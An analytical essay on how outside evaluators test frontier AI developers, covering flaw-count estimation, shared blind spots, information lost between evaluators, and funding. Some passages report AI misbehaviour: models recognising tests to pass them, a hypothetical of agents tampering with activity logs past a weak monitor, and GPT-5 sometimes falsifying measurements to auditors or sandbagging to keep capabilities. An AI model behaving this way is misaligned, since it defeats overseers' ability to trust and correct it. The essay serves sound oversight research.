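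Other studies are only a little more encouraging. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used naturally occurring defects in student projects. It found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded that researchers had mostly evaluated the formulas and that people needed more experience applying them.

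Specialisation causes the opposite error. If A concentrates on hacking and B on biology, they might find only one flaw in common, and the formula would give 300. If they find none in common, the formula requires division by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, uses a standard correction that adds one to each count, so that N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. The correction helps little. In the guide's own example, one reviewer found nothing and another found 12 flaws, and the corrected formula gives a total of 12. That would mean no flaws remain to be found, but a review that missed all 12 known flaws is weak evidence for this.

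AI evaluators would also have trouble counting m. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects overlap estimates for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until it crashes, partly because it is hard to tell when two crashes come from the same vulnerability. Jailbreaks are at least as hard to tell apart. If one evaluator gets a model to describe a dangerous experiment through role play and another does so through a long, innocent-looking conversation, it is unclear whether they have found one flaw or two. In the example with 20, 15 and 10 flaws, counting five of the ten matches as different flaws doubles the estimate from 30 to 60.

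The model also has to stay the same between the two searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of the method in which one security team finds vulnerabilities, the company leaves them unfixed, and a second team searches again. It notes that the estimate may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly. A model in training changes all the time, and few companies would want to leave a serious flaw in place to get an estimate.

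The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving adversarial testers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste time rediscovering them. Testers with the list will probably find more new flaws, but the overlap between testers' findings can then no longer be used to estimate how many flaws remain. The developer should share the list if it wants to fix as many flaws as possible, but withhold it at first if it wants to decide whether testing has gone far enough. It could also do both by running a short blind round, then a longer one in which the testers pool their findings.

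A newer approach needs no second tester. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session with an AI system will produce a kind of failure that testing has not yet shown. It builds on the Good–Turing method, which counts the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. A high count suggests that other kinds have yet to appear. If eight kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is roughly 8 in 1,000.

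The plain version of this estimate is unreliable if a developer keeps checking it and stops as soon as the number looks good. Li and colleagues give an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than the one from a simple correction of the older method.

This seems more useful for AI than overlap counts, because it measures how often users will meet an unknown failure rather than how many such failures exist. But a bound of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 unfamiliar failures in the next million sessions, and one of them could be catastrophic. The method also relies on test sessions that resemble ordinary use, or differ from it in a known way. An attacker searching for the one prompt that works does not behave like an ordinary user, so the bound is more informative about accidents than about misuse.

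### When every tester misses the same flaw

Suppose each tester misses a given flaw with probability q = 0.4. If two testers' misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

With ρ = 0.5, the chance that both testers miss the flaw is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. For the same price, the second tester cuts the chance of missing the flaw by 12 percentage points instead of the 24 expected with ρ = 0. With ρ = 1, the second tester does not reduce that chance at all.

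The effect on a third and fourth tester can be much worse. A correlation of 0.5 would arise, for example, if a quarter of all flaws were invisible to every tester's methods and each tester missed each of the others with probability 0.2. The share of flaws that everyone misses would then fall as follows:

| Testers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a quarter are invisible |
|---|---|---|
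| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 25.1% |

In the right-hand column, the third tester adds little and the fourth almost nothing. A tester with a new method that could find even half of the flaws that the existing method cannot detect would help far more than any number of additional testers using the existing one.

The best-known evidence on how far experts who work separately share blind spots comes from programming. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and deciding each answer by a vote among the finished programs. This approach, called N-version programming, depended on different teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986.

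Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

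Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at each program's own rate would have produced only about 126 such tests. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

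About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were very similar. Sharing a university doesn't explain the common faults, because the ones they had analysed all involved students from both universities. Knight and Leveson thought the specification didn't explain them either, because researchers had already used and corrected it in an earlier experiment.

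The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to invent it. Knight and Leveson quote him and three of his former students in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming "casual", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

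Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not reported whether its programs failed together more often than chance would predict. A study of 20 programs, led by a NASA researcher and involving one of the critics, had tested this and had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, so the six programs had less room to differ.

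Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument, even though they chose the quotations. Their critics asserted that a better process would make failures independent, but had no measurements to show it. Butler and Finelli of NASA went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The critics were right that a few hundred lines of student code may not represent industrial software, but Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their conclusion covered only the program they had studied.

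Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same kind of entrance test. In a million trials, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

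Extra versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. So correlated mistakes make an additional attempt less useful but not useless, as we would expect from the formula for two testers.

The explanation may carry over to AI evaluators, although the numbers don't, because writing a program is different from testing one. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suspect that people designing tests overlook the same cases that programmers do.

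AI evaluators may share blind spots for several reasons. They hire from the same small pool of people and read the same research. Many use the same open-source testing software, and some use AI models to read transcripts that are too long for a person. If two evaluators use the same model for this, and it is as credulous as METR found in its Hugging Face investigation, both may miss the same misbehaviour.

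The model under test can also be the common cause of evaluators' errors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. A model that can recognise one evaluator's artificial scenario can probably recognise another's. Five evaluators who all report good behaviour would then provide little more evidence than one. Someone reading records of the model's ordinary use inside the company would add much more, because the model has less reason to suspect a test during that use.

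### Which risks evaluators examine

Evaluators have long concentrated on a few severe risks. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six outside evaluators and their research interests as of September 2023. The table shows that list beside selected publicly known work at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025.

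| Risk or system | Evaluators with this focus in 2023 | Evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and scheming | Alignment Research Center, Apollo, Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | Apollo, METR, Transluce |
| Hacking and security | Palisade Research, RAND | CAISI, Irregular |
| Biological weapons | RAND | SecureBio |
| Models that copy themselves or automate AI research | Alignment Research Center, Palisade Research | METR |
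| Developers' monitoring of their own AI agents | None listed | METR, Redwood Research |
| Factual accuracy and responsible behaviour | Scale AI | None in this selection |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues complained that evaluators working with the leading developers appeared to study only extreme risks. They thought this neglected existing harms and harms that arise as AI interacts with economic and political forces. The right-hand column suggests this pattern has continued, though neither column is complete.

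There is a reasonable case for leaving some risks out of pre-release evaluations. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is better discovered before release, but researchers can study bias or effects on jobs afterwards, using the public version and without a contract with the developer. A risk missing from the table may therefore get plenty of attention elsewhere. The case is weaker for harms that depend on private information, such as how a company's staff use a model that the public has never seen.

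A risk may also be poorly examined even when an evaluator is listed as covering it. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for biological capabilities before its release. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four days. Anyone who checked only whether an outsider had tested Astra for biological risk would have missed whatever SecureBio had to leave out. System cards are the natural place to record such limits, but NPR reports that they can give little detail on how evaluators reached their results.

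Two evaluators can replicate each other's work only where both ask the same question about the same version of a model, so the fact that Apollo and METR both tested GPT-5.6 Sol does not by itself make their work a replication. The American and British institutes did ask the same questions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but they did so as a joint exercise, which combined their expertise without showing whether two separate teams would have reached the same answer. METR and Redwood's examination of OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026 also produced a single report. If each researcher had first kept a separate list of flaws, OpenAI could have compared the two lists and roughly estimated how many flaws both had missed, though with only two testers the estimate would probably have been too low.

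OpenAI's pilot offers a better chance of useful overlap, because three of its four assessors will examine misbehaviour in different ways, and one group's result could change how people act on another's. If METR finds that the largest training run rewarded a model for evading oversight, Apollo could hardly endorse OpenAI's claim that training did not reward subversion. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's own tests miss deception, Apollo will give much less weight to clean results on those tests when it judges whether strong tests bring out subversion.

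Some gaps would remain however many assessors OpenAI added. METR's search covers a single training run, so it may miss a problem in a smaller run. OpenAI similarly limited the Hugging Face investigation to one week out of about two months of break-ins. Ten more investigators with the same access would have studied that week more thoroughly but learned nothing about the other seven. Only wider access from OpenAI could have closed that gap.

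## How information is lost between evaluators

Evaluators can examine everything important at a developer and still leave the people who rely on them badly informed. Information loss is the difference between what all the evaluators together could conclude and what any decision-maker or reader learns. It happens when somebody has evidence that never reaches a person who could use it, or that arrives without the other evidence that shows why it matters. A coverage gap is a different problem, because the evidence was never collected. If nobody has tested a monitoring system, sharing notes won't show whether it works.

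### Two modest findings

Suppose a developer's AI agents carry out a million tasks a month inside the company. Evaluator A studies the agents and finds that they tamper with their own activity logs in one in 2,000 tasks. Evaluator B tests the monitoring system by planting examples of log tampering and finds that the monitor misses 90% of them. Neither evaluator knows about the other's work.

The expected number of undetected incidents each month is

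N × p × (1 − d)

where N is the number of tasks, p is the chance that an agent tampers with its logs during a task, and d is the share of tampering that the monitor catches. A has measured p and B has measured d, so each has to assume the other figure. A accepts the developer's claim that the monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour. B has seen no sign that the agents tamper with logs and assumes they do so once in a million tasks.

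| | Tampering | Share caught | Undetected each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 1 task in 2,000 (measured) | 95% (assumed) | 25 |
| Evaluator B | 1 task in 1,000,000 (assumed) | 10% (measured) | About 1 |
| A reader of both | 1 task in 2,000 | 10% | 450 |

Evaluator A reports a rare misbehaviour that the monitor nearly always catches, and evaluator B reports a weakness in the monitor that the agents hardly ever exploit. Each could reasonably rate its concern as modest. Someone who saw only those two ratings would probably conclude that the overall concern was modest too, but there are 18 times as many undetected incidents as A expected.

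The figure of 450 depends on the assumption that the monitor detects the agents' real tampering as rarely as it detected B's planted examples. If the agents are clumsy and B's examples were subtle, the monitor may catch much more than 10%. Only someone with both A's transcripts and B's examples could check this. A and B could learn that there may be a serious problem by sharing their conclusions, but they would need to share their evidence to work out how serious it is.

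The work at OpenAI could easily divide in this way. METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Apollo will study whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. METR may also test OpenAI's monitoring system again. It would then have both halves of the calculation, provided its own confidentiality rules let the two teams compare them.

### Partial views and firewalls

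Some information is lost as soon as several evaluators divide the work. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research, and published the reviews 16 days apart. METR can connect the two subjects because it reviewed both sections. The more of a company's research its models do, the more chances a misaligned model has to sabotage that research. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has access only for a narrow investigation and probably has to take much of the rest on trust.

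Evidence about a single incident can also end up with different groups. After METR and Redwood had investigated one week of the Hugging Face break-ins, other researchers discovered nearly 20,000 posts, according to a letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). The letter suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. METR and Redwood also could not read everything they received. They made three visits totalling six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details.

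METR's six people at Anthropic work behind a firewall, a rule that stops staff on one engagement from sharing what they learn with anyone outside it. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work, according to the French technology site Clubic. If a METR researcher outside the team suspects a problem at Anthropic, a colleague inside it may have proof but be unable to share it.

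METR had strict confidentiality rules before this engagement. In February 2026 it described six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, what it can do and when the evaluation will take place. Nobody else at METR can see the model's output. The researchers call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its maker "the playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out the truth by elimination.

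These rules make leaks less likely, but they could also hide a pattern. Suppose two METR teams find the same failure in unreleased models from two developers. Neither team can read the other's transcripts, so METR may not notice that both developers' models share the failure unless somebody has access to both projects.

Contracts can also prevent evaluators at different organisations from sharing information. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 forbid evaluators from disclosing confidential information, including their own work, "to others", with no exception for OpenAI's other evaluators. One excerpt lifts the restriction after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a finding would come too late to affect the model's release. The terms of the 2026 pilots allow more freedom to publish, but the list that Transluce has published includes no right to discuss findings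 with OpenAI's other assessors.

### What readers don't get

Redactions and publication limits can keep evidence that an evaluator has already collected out of its public report. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception in the released models but miss it in an internal one. Its public report can cover only the released models, where the tests worked. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so readers might learn that something important was missing, but not that the tests had failed on the internal model.

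Apollo's attestation rule can have a similar effect on what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Without OpenAI's attestation, Apollo would need independent proof, such as system records, to report this. The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But if no records exist, OpenAI decides whether readers find out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Using that right stops readers from mistaking silence for a clean result, although they still don't learn the missing fact.

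Redactions that do little harm to each report separately can also prevent readers from combining their findings. Suppose the developer in the thought experiment removes the words "log tampering" from both reports, because naming the weakness would help attackers. A's readers learn that agents sometimes misbehave, and B's readers learn that the monitor is weak against some category of misbehaviour, but nobody can tell that both findings concern the same behaviour. Conflicts between protecting information and sharing what is needed to assess risk are probably common. The Reuters article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites one person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators, who said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

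Summaries lose information even when nothing has to be kept secret. System cards often reduce an evaluator's work to a few paragraphs, and the evaluator may publish a longer account elsewhere, as Apollo Research did in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Apollo found that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, but that it would sometimes submit false measurements to auditors or deliberately do badly on a test to avoid losing capabilities. The goals in the model's instructions significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour. Someone who read only that GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 would not know that the rate could change considerably if a customer told the model to pursue one goal above everything else.

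A summary can preserve disagreement if its author chooses to include it. When outside assessors criticised OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others. METR also published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's response, so readers could compare the two accounts.

Results in incompatible formats are hard to combine even when readers have all of them. For GPT-5, METR measured a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), SecureBio tested virology capabilities, and Apollo measured how often the model was deceptive. Different measures made sense for these different questions, but they cause problems when two results need to be combined. In the thought experiment, the reader can multiply A's result by B's only because both evaluators counted log tampering.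 If A had reported the share of conversations containing any kind of deception, and B the monitor's average score across 12 kinds of misbehaviour, the reader would have needed the raw data to combine them.

### Who receives every full report?

Apparently nobody outside the developer receives the full findings of every assessor. Only Transluce's published terms seem to name a recipient for the unredacted findings, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore receive one assessor's full findings and may have to rely on OpenAI for the other assessors' findings. The two companies also have separate arrangements, and no outside body is known to receive the full reports from both.

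OpenAI is best placed to combine the findings because it reviews the reports before publication, but it is also the company being examined. Different teams at OpenAI may deal with different evaluators, so the company may not have anyone who reads all the reports side by side.

### The case for firewalls

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason for firewalls. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A developer may have spent heavily on an architecture or training method that a rival could profit from after one careless conversation. But this argument is much weaker when evaluators would share information only with others working at the same developer. For example, OpenAI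 has approved assessors from both METR and Apollo, so letting them discuss log tampering with each other would not reveal anything to a rival such as Google.

Security is a reason for a stricter firewall, since everyone who learns a secret can leak it or have it stolen. METR says its internal silos limit the damage if attackers get into its systems and make it harder for a dishonest employee to do harm. The security risk is a strong argument against copying transcripts from an unreleased model to four organisations' servers, but a weaker one against letting two evaluators read each other's conclusions in a room at OpenAI, on OpenAI's computers.

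Some evaluators work with rival developers. Four companies gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and few would have done so if METR's staff could freely discuss one company's models with people working at another. Without that restriction, each evaluator might have to choose a single developer, and the public would lose comparisons between companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which suggests that OpenAI also worries about where evaluators work next. Rivalry between developers justifies a firewall between METR's work at OpenAI and its work at Anthropic. But METR's embedded team at Anthropic must also keep its findings from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on something else, and that separation has to be justified by security instead.

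Firewalls also help keep second opinions independent. If Transluce knew that Apollo had found no deception, it might search less carefully, or search in the same places and miss the same problem. This seems the best reason to keep one developer's evaluators apart, but it applies only until each has reached and recorded its own conclusion. After that, keeping them apart still stops them from sharing information but doesn't make their conclusions any more independent.

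### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who tell them where to look. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni said he had also worked on the company's response to the attack.

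The researchers believe that OpenAI dismissed them on pretexts. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thinks the real reason was his months of warnings about researchers losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

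Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, cited in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

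Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her over a different allegation, involving access to an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and later could not get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders described a serious breach that the researchers' letter had not mentioned, in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.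 OpenAI has not publicly described the breach, and METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the firings were justified. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz is sceptical of OpenAI because of its record, but acknowledges that the company's description could fit anything from a pretext for firing whistleblowers to conduct that left it no choice. A company can have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees, but one with a weak case could give the same reasons. Korbak may also have thought something was part of his job that OpenAI thought was forbidden.

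Whoever is right, employees who don't know what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. The three researchers warned of this chilling effect on their former colleagues, though nobody seems to have measured it. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's terms have since provided one clear rule, that Apollo must bring OpenAI into the conversation if an employee is not on the approved list, but this is unlikely to reassure a nervous employee. The private staff interviews that METR proposed in October would help more.

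Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors less than six weeks later.

### A common recipient

The simplest remedy is to send every unredacted report to the same group. OpenAI could do this by giving the Safety and Security Committee the full findings of Apollo, METR and Goodfire as well as those of Transluce. Nobody would need to negotiate new rights between evaluators, and only one more group would see the confidential information.

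This would help only if the committee had the time and expertise to read the reports properly. METR and Redwood's summer report on OpenAI's monitoring system ran to 61 pages. If each of the four assessors wrote as much, the committee would have 244 pages to read. The finding that agents tamper with logs might be on page 40 of one report and the monitor's weakness on page 12 of another. Board members would need technical staff to notice the connection, and those staff would need permission to ask the evaluators questions.

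The committee is also part of OpenAI's own governance, although Transluce describes it as independent. A government institute that already tests unreleased models might be more credible, but developers would have to trust it with much more material than it gets now.

A common recipient could also tell the public whether redactions were misleading. As a small precedent, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which made it possible to see what the public version left out. A recipient with both versions of every report could also check whether redactions that seemed harmless in each report hid a connection between reports.

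### Letting evaluators share

The developer could instead let its evaluators talk to each other. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts allow disclosure if OpenAI permits it in writing in advance, so a letter might be enough under terms like those. Giving every evaluator the same permission would be much easier than negotiating each pair separately, since four evaluators form six pairs and eight form 28. The permission could cover findings and methods but exclude, for example, the model internals that Goodfire sees. Sharing between evaluators working with different developers would be harder to arrange because of trade secrets and possibly competition law.

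Immediate sharing would sacrifice the independence that makes second opinions valuable. Staged sharing avoids most of this loss:

1. Each evaluator works alone and lodges a dated conclusion with someone who will not reveal it.
2. The evaluators then exchange findings and as much of the evidence as the developer allows.
3. They use a short period of further access to investigate disagreements and connections.
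4. Each publishes its original conclusion along with any changes and the reasons for them.

The further access is important because when A and B compare notes, they will want to run the agents' real tampering through the monitor, and they can't do that if the developer has already taken back their laptops.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes the nearest precedent. Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models with its own in-house evaluations, and the two companies then released their findings in parallel. This shows that even direct competitors can agree on such a timetable. But each company mainly examined the other's models, so the exercise was closer to an exchange of inspections than to two independent opinions on the same model. The models were also already public, which made the exercise much less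 sensitive than embedded work.

Evaluators rarely finish at the same time. Transluce's pilot will end in January, while Apollo's could run until April if it also starts in December. If Transluce finds an urgent problem, it should tell OpenAI at once rather than wait for Apollo to finish, and it should also tell Apollo if the problem could endanger people before then. For less urgent findings, Apollo could record a preliminary view on whether strong tests bring out subversion, then read Transluce's assessment of OpenAI's tests and use it in the rest of its work. This would require little change to Apollo's schedule because it already plans two reports, the second of which will cover evaluations.

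### Standard flaw reports and a disclosure centre

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 proposal, deals with information lost between whole organisations. In it, Longpre and Appel summarise the work of 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. They argue that many independent researchers don't report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection or don't know where to send a report. Others tell only one developer, even though similar AI systems often share flaws.

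Under one proposal, researchers would submit a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it, and says which of the developer's policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report would ideally include statistics on how often the bad output appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, such as developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the center could set according to how dangerous early publication would be.

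In the thought experiment, A and B would file separate reports that both mentioned log tampering, and an employee of the centre could connect the two. The centre could also notice the same flaw in models from two developers, which METR might miss because of its silos. But the centre would hold descriptions of many unfixed flaws, which would make it an attractive target for hackers.

The proposal suits researchers who test public systems without a contract. Embedded evaluators would still need the developer's permission to file a report, and some of their most important findings don't fit the report form. For example, the finding that a company checks too few of its agents' actions is a judgement about a practice, which an outsider can't reproduce by entering a prompt. People from 24 organisations helped write the paper, including Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, the two developers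 whose consent would matter most for the embedded engagements of 2026.

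## Pooled funding for evaluators

Many of those willing to pay evaluators have a stake in the results. One proposed remedy is pooled funding, in which several payers contribute to a single fund that pays evaluators under common rules. Its supporters mainly want to make evaluators more independent of the companies they examine. A fund could also avoid paying twice for the same test, but only if it decides which evaluator does which work.

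The main ways of paying for outside evaluations differ in where the money comes from and who picks the evaluator:

| Model | Who provides the money | Who picks the evaluator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer under examination | That developer | Anthropic and Accenture |
| Free computing | The developer under examination, in kind | That developer | METR's free tokens |
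| Philanthropic grant | A foundation or individual donors | The donor picks whom to fund, the developer whom to admit | Donations to Transluce |
| Government budget | Taxpayers | The government, with the developer's consent | UK AI Security Institute |
| Pooled funding | Several payers | The fund | The proposed AI Assessment Fund |
| Compulsory levy | Every developer the law covers | Whoever the law names | None known for frontier AI |

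Some proposals finance the pool through a levy. Whether contributions are voluntary or compulsory matters most when an evaluation has angered a developer, because the developer can withdraw from a voluntary fund but not from a levy.

### Who pays today

Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, but it has said that "long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to the CNBC article in Formosa Deportiva. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic announced at the time that they would jointly sell a product to help companies adopt Claude Code, its programming tool. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's success on top of any fee for evaluating it.

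More than 100 people have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter against such arrangements. The forum is an association of evaluators and research groups, including METR and Transluce. Under the letter's proposed conditions, embedded evaluators could have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a test Accenture seems to fail, and their payment could not depend on their findings. The conditions allow an ordinary fee, which can still put pressure on an evaluator because the developer decides whether to offer another contract.

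Transluce's accounts show how hard it is to find money with no link to a developer. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and no developer gave it money directly in 2025. But 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. Donors who dislike a finding can't take a gift back, though they can decline to give again. The policy also allows Transluce to accept payment for evaluations in future if it discloses this.

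Governments pay for some of the largest teams. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less. Some programmes combine public and private money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, describes a $10.9 million AI safety programme that the US National Science Foundation runs with Open Philanthropy, a large private funder since renamed Coefficient Giving.

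Developers give grants too. Anthropic has offered $5 million, with model access and technical support, to independent researchers who build open-source tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. The grantees work independently, but Anthropic alone funds the program. Fortune (2026) reports that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. This lowers the cost of testing but doesn't cover evaluators' salaries.

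### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most detailed plan for a pool in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They argue that small evaluators can't safely depend on money from the companies they examine, and that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to replace it.

The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing the founding members together and providing the first money. It already has an AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists set up in 2023 with just over $10 million for independent research. Each leading company would then contribute, for instance, 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compare it to what large American companies pay their auditors. If all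 six of the forum's 2025 members paid at those rates, the fund would receive $60 million to $300 million a year, and foundations could add more.

Capital expenditure is a poor basis for the contribution. A developer that rents most of its computing spends relatively little on its own buildings and chips, so it could owe much less than a rival that has equally dangerous models but owns its data centres. Charging a share of all spending on computing, rented or owned, would be fairer.

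An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute managed at first, is a precedent. The administrators would set eligibility rules for evaluators, such as a record of red-teaming and good internal security, and keep a list of approved methods that they could update as the technology changes.

The fund, not the developer, would then select and pay the evaluators. An evaluator that worked with only one company would have to move on after a set period, much as UK-listed companies have to change auditors. Evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

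Koivula and Tlaie do not explain how the fund would match evaluators to jobs or what sanctions it could impose. A voluntary fund's most obvious sanction is expulsion, but an expelled member would no longer have to pay into it. Rotation also requires each new evaluator to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and in a field this small there may be nobody else qualified to take over.

### Proposals since 2025

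Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, regulators with their own funding pool, business customers in high-stakes industries, and an industry body that collects a levy. They find insurers and regulators promising because both care more about an accurate estimate of risk than about a satisfied client. But they think the evidence is too limited to recommend any funding model yet.

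The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to the US Congress a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would be a bigger change than a fund that only makes grants, because the developer could no longer choose its auditor.

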